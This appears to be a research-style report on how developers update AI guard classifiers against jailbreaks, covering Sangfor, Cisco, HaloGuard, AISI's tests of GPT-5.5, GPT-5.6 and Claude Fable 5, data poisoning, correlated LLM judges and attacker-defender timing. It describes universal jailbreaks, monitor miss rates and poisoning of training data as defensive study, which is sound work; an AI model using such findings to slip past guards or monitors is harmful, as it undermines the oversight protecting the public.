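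Sangfor produced all these results by testing its own product. The company took the six main test sets mostly from its own traffic and chose which six of the 15 threats to describe in detail. It also seems to have used the same test sets to decide whether a version was good enough to deploy, which would make the published scores somewhat too high. Ming and colleagues released the test sets, so outsiders can examine the prompts and run other guards on them.

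### Storing attacks instead of retraining

A developer can also leave the guard's parameters unchanged and give it a memory of past attacks. *From static to adaptive* (2025) describes a system called MAAG that stores a model's internal activations for each known attack. When a new prompt arrives, MAAG searches for stored activations similar to the prompt's. It also stores activations for harmless prompts, which serve much the same purpose as benign lookalikes. If a new prompt's activations are close to those of both a stored attack and a stored harmless prompt, the prompt needs further checking.

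MAAG first puts new cases in a short-term memory that the search does not include. It moves them to long-term memory only if they prove to be new attacks or particularly good examples. This reduces the risk that one wrong label will affect later decisions, or that an attacker will plant misleading records.

The main advantage of a memory is that a developer can add an attack as soon as an analyst has confirmed it. The developer can also remove the record if it causes false alarms. Retraining takes hours even in SESG, and it can change the guard's answers to unrelated prompts. But the system has to search its memory for every prompt it checks, and methods like Guard Few-shot also make the guard read the stored examples each time.

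Ming and colleagues, who are promoting a rival approach, object to memories partly because a system can't store an attack before encountering it. SESG has the same limitation, and it needs at least 30 examples, while a memory could start with one.

Their other objection is that memories generalise poorly to variants of a stored attack. Peng and colleagues' benchmark tested lookup and retraining on the same attacks and the same machine-written variants. Guard Few-shot lost less of its effect on altered attacks than Regex or Embedding did, so a memory doesn't have to be limited to near copies. But Guard Fine-tuning blocked more of both the original and the altered attacks. The benchmark covers only one simple form of lookup, and a more elaborate system such as MAAG might do better.

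Lookup is probably least suited to new harmful topics. A false claim hidden in a question about hot pot may be more similar to an honest question about hot pot than to any stored falsehood. A memory could work well as a stopgap against a jailbreak template that people copy with small changes. The developer could store the first few examples on the day they arrive and delete them once a retrained guard catches the attack without them.

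## How is an update tested, released and kept free of tampering?

A stored example can protect a system while the developer retrains its guard. Cisco uses signatures for the same purpose and releases them separately from its detection models because a new signature is less risky. It affects only the prompts that match it, while a new model can change the classification of any prompt.

### Signatures as a stopgap

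Cisco writes its signatures for YARA, a tool that security analysts originally used to identify malware. A YARA rule combines text patterns with a logical condition, such as requiring a prompt to contain at least two phrases from a list. Software picks out attacks that are suited to YARA rules, such as those that follow a template, and an analyst writes the rule.

Swanda and colleagues describe three stages of release. Cisco first runs the new signatures over every prompt it has stored and compares the matches with the old signatures' matches. If a rule meant for one jailbreak template also matches hundreds of ordinary questions, staff can correct it before it blocks anyone. Next, Cisco runs the complete guard on a large collection of prompts in a staging environment, a copy of the service that customers don't use. This step is quick and takes little computation because the detection models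 haven't changed, so Cisco can reuse their stored scores. Finally, Cisco releases the signatures to customers gradually.

Signatures can also correct false alarms, some of which need fixing before a new model is ready. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the filters on Claude Fable 5 at first reacted to the question "What is protein?" but stopped within days.

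A quick update can still do a lot of damage. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released one to collect data on possible new attack techniques, and it crashed Windows computers, according to its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2024). Swanda and colleagues cite this incident as a reason for caution, although they wrongly list it among cases of mass false positives. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) says the company has since added deployment stages and acceptance checks. The company also planned to send future quick updates to a small "canary" group first, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

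### Releasing a new model

A new detection model recognises reworded attacks better than a signature does, but Cisco takes days to weeks to release one:

1. Developers save the new model, and the logic that combines it with the signatures, as a new version of the guard.
2. Cisco installs this version in a test environment beside the current one.
3. The new version labels a selected set of stored prompts.
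4. Threat analysts and the staff responsible for the model examine where the two versions disagree.
5. Analysts change the signatures to correct any systematic errors they find.
6. Once the remaining problems are small enough, the new version enters shadow deployment on live traffic.
7. Staff look for changes in what it flags.
8. Cisco moves customers to the new version gradually and can move them back.

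Cisco never alters a version after releasing it. Even a small fix creates a new version, which runs beside the old ones, and software sends each customer's requests to the right one. Cisco can undo an update just by sending requests back to the previous version, which still behaves as it did before. Engineers can also release unrelated fixes without waiting for the model checks, because a fix can't affect the versions already in use.

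This caution delays protection, because customers don't get the new version's defences until they move to it, and a rollback removes them. Cisco therefore has good reason to keep the temporary signature until every customer has moved to the new model and it has proved stable.

### What can block a release

Swanda and colleagues list three measurements used to decide whether a version can go ahead: the changes in recall, in the share of prompts flagged, and in the false positive rate at the production threshold. Results from shadow deployment also influence the decision. The paper doesn't give the limits for these changes.

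The share of prompts flagged can hide large changes. In this invented example, two versions label the same million live prompts:

| | New version passes | New version flags |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old version passes | 997,500 | 700 |
| Old version flags | 600 | 1,200 |

The share of prompts flagged rises only from 0.18% to 0.19%, but the new version labels 1,300 prompts differently. The 700 new flags could be attacks that the old version missed or harmless prompts that customers need answered, so someone has to read at least a sample of them. Comparing the versions can't reveal attacks that both miss, which are among the 997,500 prompts that neither flags.

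Rare errors also take time to measure. Suppose a customer sends 10,000 harmless prompts a day and the false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.15%. There would be about 15 false alarms a day instead of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. After 30 days the total would be about 450 instead of 300, and the difference would be clear. A developer that pools many customers' traffic can measure the change sooner, but it may overlook a problem that affects only one customer.

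### Learning the wording of an attack

An update can pass these checks and still be no better against real attacks, because the guard may have learned how its training examples are written rather than what makes them harmful. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the security vendor Zenity, measured this effect with linear probes like the one in Anthropic's newest classifiers. The study combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total.

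Classifiers are usually tested on prompts from the same datasets as their training prompts. In Fomin's test of this kind, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then trained the probe on all the datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROC fell to 0.912, which means the chance that a random harmless prompt scored higher than a random attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four LLMs, the drop in AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

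Some of the datasets contain only attacks and others only harmless prompts, so a probe can label a prompt correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the source dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

To find these shortcuts, Fomin broke the activations down into simpler features and calculated how much of each feature's weight remained when a dataset was missing:

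*r*ⱼ = minᵢ (*w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ ÷ *w*ⱼ)

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j* in the full classifier, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset *i*. If a feature that responds to email formatting has a weight of 2, but only 0.2 when one collection of emails is left out of training, *r*ⱼ is 0.1 and the feature is probably a shortcut. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts. Standard remedies, such as giving some samples more weight in training, didn't close the gap.

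This test may be somewhat too harsh, since the missing dataset can contain a type of attack that appears nowhere else. But it is very relevant to guard updates, because when LLMs write 4,000 samples for one update, they create a dataset with its own style. The developer therefore also needs test prompts from a different source.

### Test prompts in the training data

Leakage, in which test prompts end up in the training data, makes comparisons between versions especially misleading because the new version may be the only one trained on those prompts. Suppose two versions each catch 70% of unfamiliar attacks, but 200 of the 1,000 test attacks have leaked into the new version's training data. If it catches all 200, its score rises to 76%, and the developer may release an update that is no better at catching unfamiliar attacks.

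*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) suggests that leakage may explain Qwen3Guard-8B's 57-point drop on new prompts in the test that F5 summarised. This is plausible but unproven. There were only 145 new prompts, and they may have been harder, since about half present harmful requests as research or business tasks. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, but a small gap isn't enough to recommend a guard, because one that misses most attacks in both sets would also have a small gap.

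*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A detector from the company ProtectAI had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data, but an F1 of 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, where it caught no attacks. It may have failed because ProtectAI built it to detect prompt injections, and the JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a stricter evaluation that removes duplicates across datasets, fixes one threshold at a low false positive rate and tests on whole datasets left out of training. Removing exact duplicates is not enough when an LLM has written many variants of one jailbreak, because splitting the variants at random will put near copies of the same attack in both training and testing. It is safer to split the original attacks first and write variants only of those chosen for training, as Anthropic did when it split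 its testers' prompts by date.

### HaloGuard's threat cards

A researcher who worked on HaloGuard 1.0, a pair of open-weight guard models, has proposed on the funding site Manifund that guards be trained on examples derived from descriptions of weaknesses, never on the reported attacks themselves. Software would verify new attacks, remove duplicates and group those that seem to exploit the same weakness. A reviewer would correct the groups and write a "threat card" describing each weakness. The training examples would come from these cards, vary in language, attack method and target, and include closely matched harmless examples. Attacks that didn't fit any group would wait for separate review.

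Sangfor's rewriting rules similarly describe a technique and apply it to other requests. HaloGuard's plan includes a direct test of whether this kind of abstraction helps, which would compare four guards: one left unchanged, one trained on the reported attacks, one trained on paraphrases of them, and one trained on examples from threat cards. The tests would include new attacks from known groups, unfamiliar methods of breaking a known rule, and whole families of attack missing from the training data.

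To succeed, the new guard would have to reduce successful attacks by at least 30% compared with the unchanged one. Its false positive rate could rise by no more than one percentage point, which is a generous allowance for live traffic, and its recall on older attacks could fall by no more than two points. The researcher would reject any result with signs of leakage.

The proposal describes several risks. Groups that are too broad will combine attacks that need different defences, while cards for groups that are too narrow will just be a list of individual prompts. The new examples might also be elaborate paraphrases, and the reviews might take too much time. The researcher asked for up to $169,400 for nine months of work but had not secured any funding, so there are no results yet.

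### Losing protection against older attacks

Training on a new attack can make a guard worse at recognising old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Yang and colleagues tested for it by updating AdaptiveGuard on one type of jailbreak at a time and then running it on 954 ordinary prompts, of which 640 were unsafe. The guard's F1 on these prompts was 80% when the updates could change all its parameters, and 85% when they changed only a small set of added parameters, a method called LoRA. With LoRA, F1 hardly moved during the updates.

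The 80% is probably worse than it looks, because a guard that flagged all 954 prompts would have an F1 of 80.3% (100% recall and 67.1% precision). These updates used only jailbreaks, so changing all the parameters may have taught the guard to block nearly everything. That would also explain why it caught all the new attacks.

Yang and colleagues also updated a single guard on all ten types of jailbreak in turn, and it caught every test attack. They tested it on each type only right after updating it on that type, so the experiment doesn't show whether the guard could still recognise the first type after learning the tenth.

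Sangfor retrains on all the data it has kept so that new versions still detect earlier threats. Its deployment rule compares each version only with the one before, so the score on an earlier threat could fall four points every round, or 20 points over five rounds, without blocking a release. Nothing like this happened in the six rounds that Ming and colleagues describe, but a developer could prevent it by comparing each score with the best one so far.

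### Keeping tampered data out

*Rapid Poison*, a 2026 paper, found that attackers can corrupt the training data of a rapid-response system. Developers therefore need to check the data as carefully as they check the finished guard.

Sangfor's main safeguard is human confirmation, which adds about two hours to each round. Ming and colleagues say they include this step because it keeps the examples clean and makes the system hard to poison, but they don't report testing it with tampered examples. The delay can be much longer if a threat appears on a Friday evening and nobody can confirm it until Monday.

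Confirmation covers the original examples but not the 4,000 samples that LLMs write from them. Sangfor has an LLM check those samples. A developer could also have people audit a random selection. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in *n* samples is about 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 samples and 95% for 300. At two minutes per sample, reading 300 would take one person ten hours. Several people could share the work, or they could audit a batch while the guard trains on it and discard the newly trained version if they find a problem.

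When Cisco's guard raises a false alarm, human reviewers can work out whether the model generalised badly or the automatic labellers followed the wrong instructions. The two problems need different fixes, because retraining the model on the same wrong labels would repeat the error.

Automatic filters are cheaper than human audits but have a mixed record. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several on 100 planted examples among 5,040 harmless ones. Most configurations found none of the planted examples, and the best missed more than half. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a simple quality filter caught every planted item, but the researchers hadn't tried to make the items hard to detect. Neither experiment used a guard model's training data.

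Some filters compare new data with a set the developer trusts, so that set needs protection too. *SAGE* (2026) cites a study of five such methods, all of which performed very badly once just under 1% of the trusted set was corrupt. *SAGE* proposes using a small set of examples that people have individually verified as clean or poisoned.

Records of where data came from let developers repair the damage. Cisco stores the origin of each prompt with its labels and scores. HaloGuard's plan also calls for recording how each item has changed and whether it has ever been used in training. If an analyst later discovers that a report was corrupt, the developer can use these records to find everything derived from it.

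These records matter even if a developer retrains from a clean base each time, as Sangfor does. Discarding a bad version removes the damage from the guard's parameters, but the next version will learn from the corrupt samples again unless the developer also removes them from the accumulated data. Sangfor's six rounds are good evidence that retraining on all the data limits forgetting, but they didn't test recovery from tampering.

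Tests on held-out data are the last check before release. They can detect tampering only if they include the kinds of prompts the tampering affects, so the test set needs a broad range of harmless prompts as well as attacks. The developer also has to keep the systems that write training data from changing the test set.

### When related models write and check the data

LLMs can write the training samples, check the labels and judge the finished guard. If they share a weakness, none of them will detect the resulting errors. Sangfor uses LLMs from three companies to write its samples, but all of the LLMs were weak in the language that defeated its system.

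In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of more than 350 LLMs. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company tended to agree more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model judged another, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

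These questions weren't about safety, and the 60% figure doesn't carry over directly to guard models. If the only possible labels are harmful and harmless, two models that both mislabel a sample always give it the same wrong label, so the check misses the error. The number of missed errors therefore depends on how often both models mislabel the same sample. Suppose the model that labels the samples and the model that checks them are each wrong on 10% of samples. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of the samples still have a wrong label after the check. If half of the checker's mistakes are on samples that the first model also got wrong, 5% still have a wrong label.

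A guard can also inherit mistakes from an older one. *Aegis2.0* (2025), which presents a dataset for training guard models, used a majority vote of three LLMs to label answers. The combination of LLMs and instructions was chosen by how well its labels matched those of WildGuard, an existing guard. This favours LLMs that repeat WildGuard's errors. Two of the three LLMs were Mistral models, and WildGuard is built on a Mistral model too.

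Evidence is mixed on whether LLMs favour models from their own family when judging safety. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), two models counted nearly all of their own family's answers to harmful requests as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 judged were not. The researchers had checked ChatGPT-5's judgements against a person's on only ten prompts. *MHSafeEval* (2026) found no such bias when it compared GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judges. They agreed on 60.3% of GPT-3.5's answers and 61.9% of Gemini 2.5's, so at least one of them was wrong on nearly four answers in ten.

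High agreement can be misleading too. *MUSE* (2026) compared a GPT-5.2 judge with WildGuard on 1,175 answers to single requests, and they agreed 98.3% of the time. If nearly all the answers are harmless, two judges will usually agree even if neither is good at spotting harm. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.65 implies that chance alone would have produced about 95% agreement. The judges therefore did much better than chance, but the 98.3% agreement makes the result look stronger than it is.

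Using models from different companies is still worthwhile, since they are less likely to share every weakness. Swanda and colleagues argue that a guard whose labels all come from one tool can't improve beyond that tool's abilities. Reviewers can also use disagreements between models to choose which samples to check. Such disagreements may be common. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that six LLMs often gave conflicting judgements on the same safety prompts. But reviewers who read only the disputed samples will miss errors that all the models share, so they also need to read some samples on which all the models agree.

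## Do the updates keep pace with attackers?

Most of the results so far come from companies testing their own products. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests frontier models, does not sell defences. But it relies on AI companies for much of its access to models and works with them to fix the weaknesses it finds.

### AISI's tests of successive models

By December 2025, AISI's testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tried, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the search was taking longer for some models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) said his team broke one model in about 10 minutes and another released six months later in more than seven hours. The report gives the same 40-fold increase in the time needed to find jailbreaks that get help with biological misuse.

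The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so part of the increase may come from blocking published jailbreaks. That would still be a success for developers who track the literature, but it wouldn't mean new attacks had become 40 times harder to invent.

The protection was also uneven. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across companies' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. More capable models weren't much harder to break. In a contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan, GPQA scores explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies credits the gains mainly to deliberate investment by companies, for example in separate classifiers.

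In 2026 AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop several models from helping with cyberattacks. The results below come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, Anthropic, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6. AISI lists no posts on GPT-5.6's safeguards, so the account of that test comes from OpenAI.

| Model | Testing effort | Result | After the developer's fixes |
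|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6 hours | One universal jailbreak, which worked on every forbidden request OpenAI supplied | A configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version |
| Claude Fable 5, before launch | Thousands of hours, shared with the US government, private testers and Anthropic's own staff | No universal jailbreak | – |
| GPT-5.6 | Often a matter of hours for each jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks in every round | More universal jailbreaks in each later round |

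The GPT-5.6 tests come closest to showing what repeated updates achieve. AISI reported its jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the safeguards, and AISI attacked them again. Some of the jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

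AISI's testers had information that criminals lack, because OpenAI showed them its safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policies and the classifiers' labels in real time. An outsider would probably need longer, though it is unclear how much longer. The result for Fable 5 looks far better, but it isn't directly comparable because it pools the work of several groups and comes from Anthropic.

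The 2025 and 2026 times don't form a trend either, because the long 2025 time came from a biology test and the 2026 tests covered cyberattacks. Testers are also improving. Davies says his team builds more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a jailbreak takes six hours to find both this year and next, the guard may have improved as much as the testers have.

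### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A report from outside researchers led to the suspension of Fable 5 three days after its launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates:

- 9 June: Anthropic released the model.
- 12 June: The US government imposed export controls after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.
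- 30 June: The government lifted the controls.
- 1 July: Anthropic restored access, with a new classifier trained to block the technique.

Anthropic doesn't say when Amazon's researchers discovered the technique or when the new classifier was ready. The 18 days of controls also included a review of the evidence with the government and Amazon, so they don't measure how fast Anthropic can update a guard.

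According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure. The update may not have prevented much harm. When the classifier blocks a request, the software sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found in testing that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the exploit code.

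### Noticing the attack

The argument for rapid response holds only if developers notice the attacks, later attacks resemble earlier ones, the patch arrives in time, and developers can cut off the attacker's access.

Amazon's researchers and AISI's testers reported what they found, but a criminal wouldn't. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, which will shorten the delay only for attacks that somebody reports.

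For other attacks, the developer depends on its own monitoring. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's monitors on deliberately difficult cases, and the monitors caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. Missing about one cyber case in five matters less if an attacker has to send many harmful requests. If each request had an independent 80.6% chance of being caught, five in a row would escape only about 0.03% of the time. But a jailbreak designed to evade the monitor may work every time, so a long operation would be no easier to detect than a short one.

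### Blocking its variants

Developers can often block the exact attack that prompted an update. Anthropic's 99% is one example, and OpenAI reports another. OpenAI's automated red-teaming spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks. With the best one it found, and with safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol at first completed 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. After further changes, it completed 0%.

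Neither company's figure covers variants of the attack. AISI expected more "similar" jailbreaks, which suggests that OpenAI's fixes didn't extend far beyond the reported ones. In the *Rapid Response* benchmark, a retrained guard blocked most altered attacks, but nobody had adapted those attacks to the new guard.

An older experiment shows how uneven this kind of generalisation can be. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent only one harm, giving someone usable instructions for a lethal bomb, to find out whether a narrow ban would be easier to enforce than a broad one. People judged the answers by a standard that required much more detail than Wikipedia gives.

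The researchers fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5 using 3,725 known attacks. An automated attacker then drew 338 suspicious answers from the original model but only one from the three new versions combined, which was a false alarm. Supporters of rapid response would predict this result, because the automated attacks closely resembled the training examples. But when the researchers wrote requests by hand in a different style, the new versions still gave dangerous help in 10% to 60% of attempts.

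Wang and colleagues tested five existing classifiers, and each failed against at least one kind of attack. They then built their own, which checked the user's request together with the model's answer. In a public challenge, participants found six working attacks in more than 3,000 attempts, and the researchers used those six to improve the classifier. The improved classifier withstood thousands of automated attacks, but one of 321 jailbreaks from public collections beat it consistently.

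The paper records this single failure as a 100% refusal rate, which makes the classifier look worse than it was. For each classifier, the researchers calculated the share of ordinary requests it would have to refuse to block every successful jailbreak, and counted anything above 5% as a failure. Their own classifier had no adjustable threshold, so it could have blocked the last jailbreak only by refusing everything.

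These models and classifiers are now old, and the attackers knew the classifiers' instructions, so the error rates don't apply to current guards.

### Acting before serious harm

A developer's response prevents serious harm only if it blocks the attack or the attacker before the attacker has used the model for long enough to cause that harm. Sangfor's 16 hours for a new guard and Anthropic's expected 1 to 10 days for many fixes both start after someone has found the problem, so the full time from the attack's first successful use to the block is longer than either figure.

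In its plans for GPT-5.6, OpenAI assumes that *H* is usually long. According to its analysis, a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help to fix problems. Each exchange is another chance for a classifier to block the request or for OpenAI to notice the account.

Suppose an operation takes 50 exchanges and a jailbreak gets each one past the safeguards 90% of the time. All 50 will get through only 0.5% of the time. If a universal jailbreak works on each exchange 99.9% of the time, all 50 will get through 95% of the time. This is why OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks than about ones that work for a single task.

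The best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search hardly made the model less capable, so attackers using it would not be slowed down much by a weaker model. With nothing blocking it, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without. AISI's jailbreaks also appeared to preserve the model's abilities.

For some harms, an attacker needs only one answer from the model. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives the example of a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software. Once the attacker has a description of the flaw, updating the guard doesn't remove that knowledge. If the developer found the conversation in its records, it could warn the software's maker, who would then have to fix the flaw before the attacker used it.

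For harms like this, protection has to be in place before the attack. Anthropic partly took this approach with Fable 5's biology safeguards. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched the model with a very broad classifier and spent the following weeks rewriting its rules to allow more harmless requests. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

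This reverses the usual order of updates, since the developer starts by blocking too much and later allows more. Until then, the classifier blocks some legitimate questions from biologists and students.

### Cutting off access

OpenAI can ban a suspicious account, block its requests more strictly, or remove its access to advanced biology or cyber abilities. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user's requests, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole company. These measures are less effective against someone with several accounts or stolen keys.

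Suspending the model for everyone closes those gaps, but it also blocks legitimate use. All of Fable 5's users lost access for almost three weeks over a technique that, according to Anthropic, helped people only with routine defensive work.

None of this works for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. An attacker with a copy can run it without any guard and fine-tune away its refusals. Davies reports much less progress in protecting such models than closed ones.

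Another approach is to remove dangerous material from a model's training data, so that attackers have less to extract. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models but that fine-tuning might undo the protection.

Open-weight models also limit how long a guard on a closed model can keep attackers from getting an ability. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, attackers who can't get past a closed model's guard may need to wait only about half a year for a similar model without a guard.

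### Attackers who keep adapting

Sceptics argue that attackers who study each new defence will keep beating it. AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 and the failure of every defence that Wang and colleagues tried support this view. Davies thinks defenders are "a long way from cracking it" when they face dedicated adversaries.

Defenders can reply that they don't need to stop every attack. Each new jailbreak costs the attacker time, and each failed attempt may expose the account. How much this helps depends on how quickly the attacker can replace a jailbreak that no longer works. If finding a new one takes time *S*, the share of time for which the attacker has a working jailbreak is

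*R* ÷ (*R* + *S*)

The times in this table are invented, but the one-day search is close to the seven hours AISI's team needed in 2025, assuming a normal working day.

| Time to find a jailbreak (*S*) | Time to block it (*R*) | Share of time with a working jailbreak |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 day | 10 days | 91% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 50% |
| 40 days | 10 days | 20% |
| 40 days | 1 day | 2% |

Fast updates do little to stop an attacker who can find a new jailbreak in a day. Even if the developer blocks each jailbreak within a day of its first use, the attacker has a working one half the time. Fast updates help much more when jailbreaks take longer to find.

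The formula assumes that an attacker starts looking for a new jailbreak only after losing the old one. An attacker who keeps a spare jailbreak may never lose access. One person can also find a jailbreak and share it, so that everyone else spends almost no time searching. And if automated techniques like AISI's spread, attackers could replace days of expert work with computing time.

The formula also leaves out bans, the risk of arrest and the chance that an attacker gives up, all of which help the developer. These probably matter most for amateurs who need a model's help over several weeks. A well-funded group can afford a longer search and more accounts, and a group that needs only one answer may get it before the developer can respond.

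### Measurements that would settle the question

To judge whether updates keep pace, outsiders would need to know how long developers take to respond to a new jailbreak, how long attackers take to find a replacement for it, and how well the updated guard handles attacks made after the update. Developers and testers publish only part of this information.

| Measurement | What is public |
|---|---|
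| Time from an attack's first use to protection | No figure from Anthropic for Fable 5 or from OpenAI for GPT-5.6 |
| Time from a confirmed threat to a new guard | Sangfor's 16 hours, and Anthropic's estimate of 1 to 10 days for many fixes |
| Expert time to find a new universal jailbreak | AISI's times for a few models, some of them unnamed |
| Success of the original attack after the update | Under 1% for the Fable 5 technique, and 0% for one attack on GPT-5.6 |
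| Success of new attacks after the update | AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6, but no rate |
| Extra false alarms | An increase for Fable 5, but no figure |

The most important gap is the time from an exploit's first use until customers are protected from it. A developer that keeps its customers' prompts could estimate this by searching old traffic for the exploit after confirming an attack, then counting the days from the earliest match until every customer had the update. The estimate would be too short if the attacker had started with a version that the search missed.

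Scores on a fixed set of attacks are easier to produce but measure less. OpenAI reports that Astra, a newer model, refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement in the main model's refusals, but it doesn't show how long a skilled tester would need to find a new jailbreak for Astra, or how much the classifiers around the model contribute.

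A better test would have two similar teams attack the guard, one before an update and one after. Both teams would need the same access, time and definition of success, and the second team shouldn't know what the developer had changed. They would also have to test the version that customers use, which AISI could not do with GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

Government testers are well placed to measure whether updates keep pace with attackers, because Anthropic has promised to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks and to share the resulting safeguards for independent testing. If the testers published how long each new safeguard withstood attack, and Anthropic published how long it took to build, outsiders could compare the two.
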